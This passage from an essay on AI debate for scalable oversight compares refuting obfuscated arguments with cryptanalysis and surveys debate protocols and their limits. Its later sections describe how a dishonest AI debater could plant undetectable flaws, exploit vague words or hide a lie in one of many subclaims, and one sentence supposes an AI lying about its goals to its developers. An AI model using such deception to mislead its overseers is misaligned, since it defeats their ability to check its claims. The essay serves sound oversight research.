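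Other biases have the opposite effect. A competition attracts new and ambitious designs, because conservative ones are often too slow or have very large keys. Robert McEliece's 1978 design, which hides a type of error-correcting code by scrambling it, is a conservative one. A large computation broke its original key size in 2008, but longer keys restored the security margin. The smallest public key in the modern version takes up about 260 kilobytes. Hiding a different code in much the same way can be insecure. In 1992, a polynomial-time attack broke a version that used Reed–Solomon codes.

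So skilled people who try to hide structure fail about half the time or more when other skilled people have years to look for it. A builder who improvises a hard problem in the middle of a debate should expect to do worse. But the builder may not need a scheme that lasts. Merkle and Hellman's scheme survived for four years and SIDH for eleven, so during those years either would have been good enough for a debate that ends in an afternoon.

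### Factoring and the HAWK signature scheme

AI systems have started to shorten those survival times. From 2020 until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had 829 bits. PostQuantum.com reported that month that Eric Lu of Cognition had used the coding agent Devin to factor an 862-bit challenge number, and that 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic had used Claude to factor an 896-bit one. The agents adapted existing open-source programs for graphics processors and ran them on idle machines.

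This was better engineering applied to a known method, the number field sieve. By the standard estimate of the method's running time, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as an 829-bit one, and a 1,024-bit number takes about thirty times as much work as an 896-bit one. Weis considered 1,024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors. RSA-2048 would take tens of billions of times as much work as the 896-bit number, so the records barely affect the builder who claims that RSA-2048 has no factors.

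An attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was also in NIST's competition, did involve a new idea. Anthropic's researchers found it using the model Claude Mythos Preview, as *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes. The model had earlier found many mistakes in encryption programs, but this flaw was in the mathematics. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and the attack uses a symmetry of that lattice that nobody had noticed. Constantin's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (2026) reports that the model took 60 hours and about $100,000 to halve the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so an attack that had needed 2^128 steps would now need only 2^64.

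The researchers tested the attack on HAWK-256, a small version intended as a challenge for attackers. The attack recovered the key in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). No product used HAWK, and it has since left the competition.

These figures suggest that refuting a false claim is harder for the first refuter than for later ones. The first refuter to face a new kind of hidden structure has to discover an attack, which in this case cost $100,000. Later refuters only have to run it, which takes about 355 core-hours for a key of the challenge size. A builder who reuses the same trick therefore loses most of the advantage once someone publishes a successful attack. To keep that advantage, the builder has to keep inventing new ways to hide structure, and the record in NIST's competition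 suggests that many of those will be bad.

The same project made much less progress against AES, which has been a standard since 2001 and is the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin remains. Claude removed a guessing step from a known attack on seven rounds, which made it 200 to 800 times faster, a gain of eight to ten bits. Nobody uses the seven-round version, and SC Media reports that the attack still requires an impractical amount of chosen data.

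### Lattices with and without structure

Most of NIST's new standards also rely on lattices. A lattice key hides short steps between grid points behind a description that uses only long ones. In an unstructured lattice, that description is a large table of numbers. The standards save space by using structured lattices, where one row of the table determines many others. For each block of 256 rows, the key holder can publish 256 numbers instead of 65,536.

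On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published papers showing that a quantum algorithm, found by unreleased Claude models, can exploit the repetition that makes this saving possible. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a review group of outside cryptographers, gives the algorithm's running time as *n*^O(log *n*), where *n* is the block size and the number of blocks is fixed. That is quasi-polynomial, like the search for a planted clique. Cryptographers had believed the difficulty grew much faster than this.

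The attack has no practical effect on keys in use. CIRG estimates that breaking the smallest versions of the two standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. The standards also reach higher security levels by adding blocks while keeping *n* at 256, so the new algorithm's advantage for large *n* doesn't apply to them.

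Anthropic nevertheless said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", as quoted in Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* (2026). It found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream structured or unstructured schemes. Other papers in the collection strengthened the theory behind unstructured schemes, and CIRG regards all this as meaningful evidence that those schemes are secure. The search produced evidence both for and against security, and a list of successful attacks would have left out the evidence for it. CIRG asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.

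A similar gap between theory and practice appeared in October, when OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely used assumption that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm does no better than exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large. Theorists can no longer cite the hypothesis as evidence that a problem is hard, but the algorithm doesn't make it any easier to find a solution planted among a few thousand variables.

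### Attacks that nobody can check

An announced attack is itself a claim, and some are false. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen posted a paper with a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems. *That IACR preprint* (Aaronson, 2024) records that Chen withdrew the claim less than two weeks later, after a bug came to light. No large quantum computer existed to run the algorithm, so experts had to read the argument until they found the faulty step. Castryck and Decru's attack on SIDH was easier to check, because anyone could run their program and watch it recover a key.

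Some attacks are kept secret. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that the flaws are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected what others had said by 4 December. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that the weaknesses affect P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. If it is, refuting the claim that RSA-2048 has no factors takes less work than with any published method.

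Soghoian also says the US National Security Agency may already have known. The agency says it employs more mathematicians than any other organisation in the country, and it has revealed almost nothing about its codebreaking since the Second World War. A scheme that looks unbroken may therefore have been broken years ago by people with good reason to keep it secret.

A company that can break RSA could prove it without revealing how, by publishing the factors of a challenge number that no known method can factor in practice. Anyone could check them with one multiplication. But a weakness that makes an attack slightly easier and still infeasible can't be demonstrated this way, so outsiders have to take the company's word for it or wait to read the argument.

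## Debate protocols designed against hard-to-find flaws

An attacker in cryptography has to take the problem as the builder sets it, but the designer of a debate can choose what a debater must write down, what the opponent must point to and how the judge awards points. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several protocols (sets of rules) meant to let a refuter with ordinary computing power defeat a false claim. The drawback is that honest debaters can no longer win with every true argument.

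### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, leave the builder nowhere to hide a flaw. They consider questions that somebody could settle by following an agreed list of instructions, such as a plan for reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Some instructions are mechanical. Others call for human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw, and there the debaters predict what a person would say. The debate then has three steps:

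1. The prover, who is the debater making the argument, writes out every step and its result.
2. The opponent names one step that is supposedly wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a person if it involves human judgement. The opponent wins if the step is wrong, and the prover wins if it is right.

If the prover's final answer is false, at least one step must be wrong. The refuter follows the same instructions and names the first step where the results differ. If the refuter is lying instead, every step is correct and the refuter has no error to name.

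When following the instructions takes *T* steps, the honest refuter's work is at most a constant times *T* log *T*. The judge asks people only a fixed number of questions, however large *T* is. The builder also has to write out *T* steps, so the refuter does at most about log *T* times as much work as the builder, or about 20 times as much for a million steps. Making a false transcript is still easy, since the builder only has to change one line of a true one. Lying is harder than refuting in the sense that a refuter doing a modest amount of work always beats the builder, even if the builder has unlimited computing power.

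Under these rules, the builder who claims that RSA-2048 has no factors would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which takes about 10^308 lines, rather than stop at a few intervals. If the agreed instructions are a primality test, the builder would have to falsify a line of the test, and the refuter would find that line by running the test.

Debaters must still find any missing witnesses themselves. In the version for claims that a solution exists, the honest prover has to find the solution before presenting it and writing out the check. Someone who wants to refute "*y* has no preimage" likewise needs to find a preimage.

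Another version allows for disagreement among people. The prover states what fraction of people would answer yes to each question, and the two debaters jointly generate a random number that decides which answer the argument continues from. The opponent can stop the argument at any step and have the judge check the stated fraction by asking many people the question.

This works only if small errors in the fractions have a small effect on the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a survey, where a few mistaken answers barely change the average but a single one changes whether the number of yes answers is odd. If an error of one percentage point in every fraction can move the final probability by *K* points, the number of people to ask grows with *K*². Even for *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million answers to settle one disputed step. The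 "fixed number" of questions can therefore be very large, although proofs of this kind often use far larger constants than practice needs.

### Splitting a claim into harder claims

An argument can be too long for anyone to write out in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a language model that has learned efficient shortcuts from its training data. The model may answer quickly, but an argument for its answer that people could check might have as many steps as the training data has words.

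In a recursive debate, the prover expands only the steps that the opponent disputes. Suppose an argument has a thousand steps that only an AI system can follow, and each breaks down into a thousand steps that a person can check, for a million in total. The prover writes out the thousand top-level steps, the opponent picks one, and the prover expands it. The opponent then picks one of the smaller steps for the judge to check. The prover has written 2,000 steps instead of a million. With a third level of the same size, it would write 3,000 instead of a billion.

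The judge has even less to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed that if a circuit of *s* simple logical operations can compute the answer, the judge can decide the debate correctly by inspecting log₂ *s* + 3 bits of it. For a billion operations that is 33 bits. The debaters' work, rather than the judge's attention, therefore limits recursive debate.

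The opponent has to know which step to name. If the prover writes out the whole argument, the opponent can recompute any line, but a top-level step in a recursive debate may be a question that neither debater can answer. The prover can fill all thousand lines with such questions, as in the interval argument about RSA-2048, and give answers of which exactly one is wrong. The opponent then has to expand every line to find the error, which brings the total back to a million steps.

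### Planting a problem to expose the builder

A builder who answers a thousand unanswerable questions also makes a false claim about their own ability. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes that the refuter plant a problem of their own to expose that claim.

In the factoring example, the refuter privately picks two primes as large as the hidden ones and multiplies them. The refuter then asks a copy of the builder that has not seen the debate whether the new number has a factor in a certain interval. If the copy bluffs and answers wrongly, the refuter can continue the debate on the planted question and win by producing the factor. Otherwise the refuter has to go back and pick a step from the builder's original argument.

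For the challenge to work, the refuter must be able to make a question with a trapdoor that lets the refuter, but not the builder, answer it. The builder must also be unable to tell these planted questions from the ones that come up in the debate. Otherwise, the builder would admit ignorance about the planted questions and keep bluffing about the rest.

Planting a problem with a known solution can be as hard as solving a random one. In a proof-of-work problem, like those that Bitcoin miners solve, the question is a random string *x*, and the solution is a string *w* for which the hash of *x* and *w* together has a required value, such as all zeros. With a 60-bit hash, finding *w* takes about 10^18 tries. To plant such a question, a refuter must find a matching pair of *x* and *w*, which also takes about 10^18 tries, even though the refuter can choose both strings.

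A small change to the problem makes planting easy. The question now includes both *x* and a target *y*, and the task is to find a *w* that makes the hash equal *y*. The refuter picks *x* and *w* at random, computes *y* with one hash, and asks about *x* and *y*. Without *w*, nobody can feasibly distinguish this *y* from a random string. Planting works here because the refuter can adjust part of the question to fit the solution. The refuter can do the same in 3-SAT, by choosing which values each clause lists, and in planted clique, by adding edges. But a copy of the builder could recognise a carelessly planted 3-SAT formula by counting, so the refuter would need a planting method that is harder to detect.

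The article also examines a recipe that works for any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The refuter picks a question and a possible solution at random. If the solution fails the check, the refuter asks instead for something that fails it, so the refuter always knows an answer. This reversal can turn an easy kind of question into a hard one. For example, a computer can easily tell whether there is a route of at most ten kilometres between two places, but finding a route longer than ten kilometres that visits no place twice is NP-hard in general. Under a protocol that relied on this recipe, honest debaters would have to solve such problems.

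A commenter asked what happens if the fresh copy answers "I don't know", which might be honest and still prove nothing about the original claim. Someone who built a number from two secret primes knows its factors, but not the factors of the refuter's number. One of the article's two writers replied that the refuter would need a reason to think the two problems were equally hard for the builder. Repeated answers of "I don't know" would then count as evidence against the builder's original claim. They did not know how to turn that kind of similarity into a usable assumption, and soon moved on to a different protocol.

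### Estimating where the flaw might be

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, the refuter doesn't have to find the flaw. They only have to give reasonable odds on where it might be. In the version that they revised in July 2026, the debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
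2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw picks one combination according to these probabilities, and an agreed rule determines whether it would make the claim true. On average, the prover gains if the earlier estimate was off in the direction they named, and loses if it was off in the other direction.
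5. The prover chooses one subclaim to continue with. The estimator's probability for it becomes the new estimate, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. When the subclaims are simple enough, the judge decides the last one directly and scores the estimate for it.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also receives a small bonus if an answer sampled using the estimator's first probability matches the prover's answer.

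Suppose the builder supports a false claim with 100 subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives the main claim probability 0 and gives probability 1/100 to each combination in which exactly one subclaim is false. Every such combination makes the main claim false, so these estimates are consistent and the prover gains nothing in step 4.

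Each subclaim now has a 99% chance of being true, and the builder has to bet that one of these estimates is too low or too high. If they pick a subclaim at random and bet that its estimate is too low, they gain 0.01 points 99% of the time and lose 0.99 points 1% of the time, for an average of zero. Betting that the estimate is too high also averages zero. Splitting the subclaim into another hundred doesn't help, because each of these has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing the flaw.

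In ordinary recursive debate, the refuter loses if nobody can find the flaw. Here the builder gains nothing if nobody can find it.

### What the theorems guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one theorem about honest provers and one about dishonest ones. Both theorems use the number of rounds *d* and ρ, which measures how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion.

The completeness theorem covers an honest prover who knows the answer to every subclaim and splits the claim in a sufficiently stable way. On average, this prover earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), however much computing power the estimator has. The soundness theorem covers every prover, including one who uses obfuscated arguments. For each prover's strategy there is an estimator that limits the prover's average earnings to

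(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by working harder. A prover who is always wrong therefore earns at most η. It follows that if the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as possible, the prover's best strategy is to answer almost every question correctly. This is an average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right verdict on any particular one.

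The estimator in the soundness theorem is a circuit of size O(*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*²/η²), where *n* is the length of the question. Each part of the circuit may also consult the prover's strategy. The factor *q* · 2^(3*q*) is 128 for two subclaims, about 10^10 for ten and about 10^92 for a hundred, because the general method tracks every combination of true and false subclaims. The example with 100 subclaims didn't need this method because one simple pattern covered all the possibilities. The margin η must also be smaller than the honest prover's reward, so each extra round multiplies the bound by about ρ². The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists further limiting the debaters' computation as an open problem.

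The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but gives no practical way to build one. It starts with an estimator that assigns every combination the same probability. If the prover has a test that distinguishes the estimates from the truth on average, the proof shifts the estimates to defeat that test, and repeats until no test works. Only a limited number of shifts are needed, so the final circuit stays small. However, each shift requires the true answers to the subclaims, which may take exponential time to compute. Developers would have to hope that training finds a similar estimator without those answers.

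### Stability

The estimator can also be the dishonest one. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true, and the estimator again gives each a probability of 99%. The honest prover knows that every subclaim is true, but each estimate is only one percentage point too low, so the prover gains 0.01 by picking a subclaim and saying "too low."

Whether this is enough depends on ρ, because the bonus at the start is 1/ρ² in this debate, which splits the claim only once. If ρ is 4, the estimator's lie takes a bonus of 0.0625 from the prover and gives back only 0.01, so the estimator gains by lying. If ρ is 100, the bonus is 0.0001 and the estimator doesn't gain by lying. But then the reward for honesty shrinks by a factor of 100 with each extra round, and training would need an enormous number of debates to detect it.

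An honest estimator facing a false claim can therefore make the same estimates as a dishonest estimator facing a true one. Because the protocol can't distinguish these cases, it rejects the argument in both unless the prover can find a more stable one.

A decomposition is ρ-stable if the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of the published studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all *q* subclaims to be true, one error is enough to overturn it, so ρ is *q*.

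The first version of the paper defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and corrected it for the 2026 revision, which uses the overall probability of each subclaim.

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The prover splits a claim into subclaims and marks each one true or false. If the opponent shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how the subclaims support the conclusion, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

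For example, suppose the prover says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim and that the majority decides. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so the prover must have marked at least 17 of the 66 wrongly. An opponent who knows nothing about the papers and picks one of the 66 at random has a chance of at least 17/66, or about 26%, of picking a false subclaim. Over *d* rounds, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ^*d*. An honest prover never loses under these rules, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject the claim after a single loss.

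The table gives the number of repetitions that guarantee a 99% chance of catching a lie in three rounds, if every round has the same structure.

| Prover's argument | False subclaims needed for a false conclusion | ρ | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers agree, and the majority decides | 17 | 3.9 | About 270 |
| 50 of 99 papers agree, and the majority decides | 1 | 50 | About 580,000 |
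| All 99 steps must be correct | 1 | 99 | About 4.5 million |

This protocol removes some weaknesses of prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee holds for each individual question, and the honest strategy is best whatever the other side does, whereas in prover-estimator debate the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the judge can only ask people questions and can't inspect how they arrive at their answers. Any such protocol needs about ρ^*d* questions to find the flaw reliably. So when every decomposition of an argument is unstable, changing the rules of debate can't make the flaw much easier to find unless the new rules use something more than people's answers.

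### Barnes's objection

Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments with Christiano in 2020, praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary of prover-estimator debate, but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge could always have defeated them by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was to avoid rejecting long, honest arguments too, and Barnes thought the protocol didn't solve the examples in the 2020 article. Barnes also called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading, but the 2026 revision kept it.

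Irving agreed with the comment. The summary already included the caveat that the theorems don't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. Another debate researcher, Jacob Pfau, replied that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments probably hadn't realised that the problem was only about accepting honest arguments, so the result should change their view. He also asked whether Barnes doubted that the estimator's circuit was small enough to matter in practice.

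Barnes seems to be right about what the theorems establish. They remove the builder's advantage, since the refuter no longer has to search for the flaw. They do this by making unstable arguments lose, even true ones, so a debater who knows the right answer may be unable to win with it.

Barnes suggested looking for a protocol that tests whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. The proof behind a primality test would pass, because a debater who understands the mathematics can quickly see whether a proposed lemma is correct, but the list of intervals would fail. Such a protocol could accept a long argument in which every step matters, as long as the debaters understood it well enough to find a mistake.

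Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed a way to make some arguments stable. If each basic claim rests on enough independent evidence, a prover can combine the evidence by repeated majority votes, a method John von Neumann used to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. They proved that this works under the first version's definition of stability. The judge would still need some reason to believe that the evidence is independent.

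### When the builder knows where the flaw is

The builder in the example with 100 subclaims earned nothing because they didn't know which subclaim was false. A builder who planted the flaw can choose that subclaim, say that the 99% estimate is too high, and gain 0.99 points when the judge checks it, which is far more than an honest prover earns. Training would therefore reward builders for making more false arguments and exposing the flaws themselves.

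The soundness theorem rules this out by giving the estimator access to the prover's strategy. The estimator can find out which subclaim the prover would choose and which way they would bet, and adjust the probability before giving it. This access is how the theorem formalizes Irving's assumption of shared heuristics. Two copies of one language model have the same general abilities, but if one copy privately multiplies two primes during the debate, the other doesn't automatically have those primes. Irving said that any such protocol therefore needs some guarantee that the estimator has the same information as the prover, such as access to the prover's reasoning.

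Neither doubly-efficient debate nor the protocol of Li and colleagues needs this guarantee. In doubly-efficient debate, the refuter can recompute every line without knowing how the builder chose it. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the opponent picks subclaims at random, so the builder can't steer the debate away from the false ones.

### Encodings that spread a flaw

An obfuscated argument is hard to refute because its flaw is in one place. Probabilistically checkable proofs encode an argument so that any error affects a large part of the text, where a few random checks are likely to find it. According to a theorem from the 1990s, any solution that a computer can check in polynomial time can be encoded so that reading just three randomly chosen bits gives a real chance of catching an error.

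The encoding relies on the fact that two different polynomials of degree 1,000 agree at no more than 1,000 points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. Suppose a prover turns an argument into a polynomial of degree 1,000 and lists its values at a million points. Changing one line of the argument gives a different polynomial, so at least 999,000 of the values change. A judge who compared one random value with the correct one would notice the change at least 99.9% of the time. The judge doesn't have the correct values, so the full construction also tests whether the list comes from such a polynomial and whether the polynomial represents a valid argument.

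A debater may be unable to produce this encoding, because doing so requires the complete argument and recursive debate exists for arguments too long to write out. The tests also need exact instructions for checking each step, which nobody has for human judgement. An encoded question may have a 7 where every real question has a 0 or a 1, and a person cannot answer it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the theorem is false when checking a proof involves consulting a black box, such as a person whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

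Irving made a related point in explaining why the prover must know the answers to all the subclaims. Without that requirement, a prover could extend any problem to such in-between questions, which would supply as much independent evidence as anyone wanted and make every argument stable. But the answer to an in-between question is generally a weighted sum of the answers to all the original ones. If 30 yes-or-no choices define a question, the sum has about a billion terms, so a debater who can easily answer any single original question may still be unable to compute it.

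A judge who could rely on random checks might not need a second AI to argue the other side. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, argue that it may be unrealistic to expect two AI systems to be equally capable and one of them to be truthful. They use a single prover instead, and show that random checks work if the computation's result stays the same even when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. If that fraction is 1%, the judge must ask people a constant multiple of 100 questions, however long the computation is. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every computation, because when a result depends on every answer, the judge must check them all.

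The most efficient protocols that Chen and colleagues describe are secure only against a prover limited to polynomial time. They rely on cryptographic tools such as hash trees, which commit the prover to a long list of answers before the judge chooses which to check. To change an answer afterwards, a dishonest prover would have to find two inputs with the same hash. Here the hard problem protects the judge because the prover can't solve it.

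## How an argument in words differs from a cryptographic problem

The theorems about debate do not show whether ordinary subjects contain subclaims that neither debater can resolve. Someone arguing about a large number can create such subclaims by splitting an interval, but in an argument about a bridge, a medicine or a law, they have to be found in the subject itself.

Suppose a builder has to argue in a debate that an old steel bridge can safely carry 40-tonne lorries. It can't, because one of its 1,024 welds is too weak. Both debaters know many similar bridges and are sure that this one is unsafe, but neither knows which weld is weak.

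### Who chooses the problem

A cryptographer who needs a number that is hard to factor multiplies two large primes, and can start again if the product has some weakness. The builder in the bridge debate is given both the bridge and the question and chooses only the subclaims, so they can't switch to a bridge that is harder to inspect. They also can't base the argument on factoring a number like RSA-2048, because nothing about the bridge follows from its factors. This helps the refuter, since nobody designed the question to be hard.

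The refuter loses this advantage when the builder also makes the thing under discussion. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, from Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker*. Moses held no elected office, but he drafted New York State laws with a few key phrases that gave him enormous power, and legislators passed the laws without noticing. An AI system that drafts a law or writes a program likewise chooses the text the refuter has to examine.

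Such a builder may not even need a plan. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a software change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can't say exactly where, and the programmer probably can't either. The judge can at least reject the work and ask for a version that is easier to check, which isn't possible with a bridge.

### Where a secret could come from

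Two copies of one model have learned the same things about bridges, so the builder can have information that the refuter lacks only if it comes from random choices or reasoning that the refuter can't see.

Coin tosses alone can create a secret about a number by determining its prime factors. They can't make a weld weak, but the builder can use them to choose where to put a lie. Suppose the builder's report quotes 1,000 inspection records, and the builder spends a minute falsifying one quotation at random. A refuter who needs five minutes to compare each quotation with the original will take about 42 hours on average to find the false one. The builder can increase this time only by quoting more records.

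Private reasoning could give the builder a better secret, such as a subtle error that took hours to devise, unless the refuter can read that reasoning. The need for a secret still helps the refuter when the debaters are copies of one model, but it helps much less between people. For example, the seller of a used car may know that the gearbox is failing, and the buyer has no access to that knowledge.

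### Vague words

Words can change their meaning partway through a debate, unlike a mathematical claim such as "this number has no factor below *X*". This gives the builder tricks that take much less effort than constructing a hard problem.

One of the physics questions Barnes and Christiano used was about what happens to the water level when icebergs containing different things melt. On Filan's podcast, AXRP (2021), Barnes recalled that a debater had used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air bubble inside it in one part of the argument, and only the ice in another. Each part looked fine when read on its own.

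The builder needs only one ambiguous phrase to do the same with the bridge. The builder claims that the steelwork is "strong enough", and that if it is strong enough, the bridge can carry the lorries. If the refuter disputes the first claim, the builder says "strong enough" means strong enough for today's traffic. If the refuter disputes the second, the builder says it means strong enough for 40-tonne lorries.

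Barnes and Christiano countered this trick with cross-examination. The system saves a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which claim is in dispute, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. If it chooses between two meanings at random, five separate enquiries will all get the same answer only one time in sixteen. Barnes added that a refuter who is a copy of the same model should be able to predict the answer, and so know which claim to dispute. People can't be copied, so in debates between people, a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

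Vagueness can also make it unclear whether an argument has a flaw, because some claims are neither clearly true nor clearly false, such as "the king of France is bald" when France has no king. Barnes and Christiano therefore had the judge decide which of two answers was better, which makes a flaw a matter of degree. For example, the builder might say that a subclaim is 99.99% likely to be true when the honest estimate is 98%. If the judge favours whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the builder wins 98% of the time.

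Barnes and Christiano's remedy was a scoring rule that penalises overconfidence. Over 100 debates under a standard logarithmic rule, the builder would gain about 0.02 points in each of 98 and lose about 5.3 in each of the other two. The builder would lose almost 9 points overall by exaggerating, but the judge needs many debates to see this loss.

An argument can mislead without containing a false sentence. Scott Alexander argues in *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media Very Rarely Lying* that news outlets, including fringe ones, seldom make up facts, but mislead by reporting true facts without others that would put them in context. A refuter who checks such an article sentence by sentence will find nothing false. Barnes and Christiano's rules let the refuter instead dispute whether the answers given so far support the conclusion.

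Barnes and Christiano acknowledged that a builder in a free-form debate may have little use for an obfuscated argument, because so many easier tricks are available. Obfuscated arguments matter more under strict rules, which remove the easier options.

### More than one way to show that a claim is false

A typical hash output has only one or two preimages, and a refuter who can't find one has nothing else to show the judge. But a false claim that a bridge is safe conflicts with many facts. The bridge may sag too far under a test load, another bridge of the same design may have collapsed, and the original drawings may give a limit of 30 tonnes. The refuter can use any of these facts to argue that the bridge is unsafe without knowing which weld is weak, much as a primality test shows that RSA-2048 has factors without finding them.

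Several independent lines of evidence are much stronger than one. If each of seven lines is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time. If all seven indicate that the bridge is unsafe, the builder has to overturn four of them to change the majority, and needs a separate false argument for each. Barnes suggested in 2025 that the honest debaters in the physics debates might have done better if they had relied more on independent evidence.

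The calculation fails if the evidence isn't independent. If all seven lines go back to one engineer's report, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open the question of whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent.

For some questions it is hard to think of any independent evidence. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau proposed asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when the debaters can read the proof and the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the debaters would have to argue about which proof seems more natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like for that question.

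Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, argued in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008) that liars underestimate how many facts their lies conflict with. Someone who invents a business trip may have to invent a secret client, then a reason their boss can't come to the phone. Someone who lies to a geologist about where a pebble came from doesn't know which features of the stone could expose them.

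Yudkowsky used the pebble again in *Dark Side Epistemology*, where a liar says that a pebble from a driveway came from a beach. He then had to add a correction, because a geologist commented that most driveway pebbles do come from beaches, so a geologist couldn't tell the difference. Facts may therefore be less connected than someone confident of refuting a lie expects.

Readers of the 2008 essay raised other doubts. One wrote that people rarely check even blatant lies. Another suggested that an AI could lie about its goals, and that no outside fact would expose the lie until the AI acted on those goals. This is a serious exception for AI debate because a system's goals are among the things its developers most want to ask about.

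False beliefs can also support one another. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's article pointed out that people argue most about subjects on which their worldviews differ, and that worldviews are nearly self-consistent. Each time a critic finds a contradiction, the believer can explain it away with another false belief from the same set. But such a set takes a long time to develop, so it helps someone defending an established doctrine more than someone who has to invent a falsehood during a debate.

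Having several kinds of evidence helps the refuter a lot if the rules let them use it. If the rules only let the refuter attack steps in the builder's argument, the load test and the drawings may never come up.

### Length

A cryptographer who is worried about faster computers can lengthen the key, and each extra bit doubles the refuter's search. A builder who writes out a whole argument can't get the same advantage by adding steps, because doubling the number of steps doubles the time it takes to write the argument and only about doubles the time it takes to check it step by step.

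Brandolini's law, the best-known statement about the effort of refutation, describes a fixed ratio of this kind. It holds that refuting bullshit takes "an order of magnitude" more energy than producing it. *Slopaganda* (2025) traces the law to a facetious tweet by Alberto Brandolini, so it isn't a measurement, but taken literally it implies a ratio of about ten at any length. Refuting an hour's work would take ten hours, and refuting a hundred hours' work would take a thousand. With a hash, by contrast, adding ten bits to the secret multiplies the ratio by 1,024.

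A ratio of ten can still overwhelm critics in public. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out that fake news is cheap to produce and spreads faster than true news on social media. Corrections have to match the scale and speed of false news, and they achieve nothing if the people who believed the false story never see them. According to *Slopaganda*, generative AI makes this worse because it can produce different propaganda for each small audience, whereas every reader of a newspaper sees the same page.

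Much of this disadvantage comes from the difficulty of reaching an audience. A correction that arrives too late fails even if its author found the error in a minute. In AI debate, the refuter sees everything the builder submits, and the same judge hears both sides. The work on misinformation is therefore good evidence that false claims will do well in public, but much weaker evidence that their flaws will be hard to find.

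Recursive debate, however, gives the builder something like a key of adjustable length, because each round doubles the size of the full argument and the builder doesn't have to write it out.

### Subclaims with a 50% chance of being true

Barnes and Christiano's general recipe for obfuscated arguments uses this doubling, and it is the best case for comparing ordinary arguments to cryptography. Unlike their logical version with coin-toss statements, it is meant for real subjects:

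1. Start with an answer to defend, which may or may not be true.
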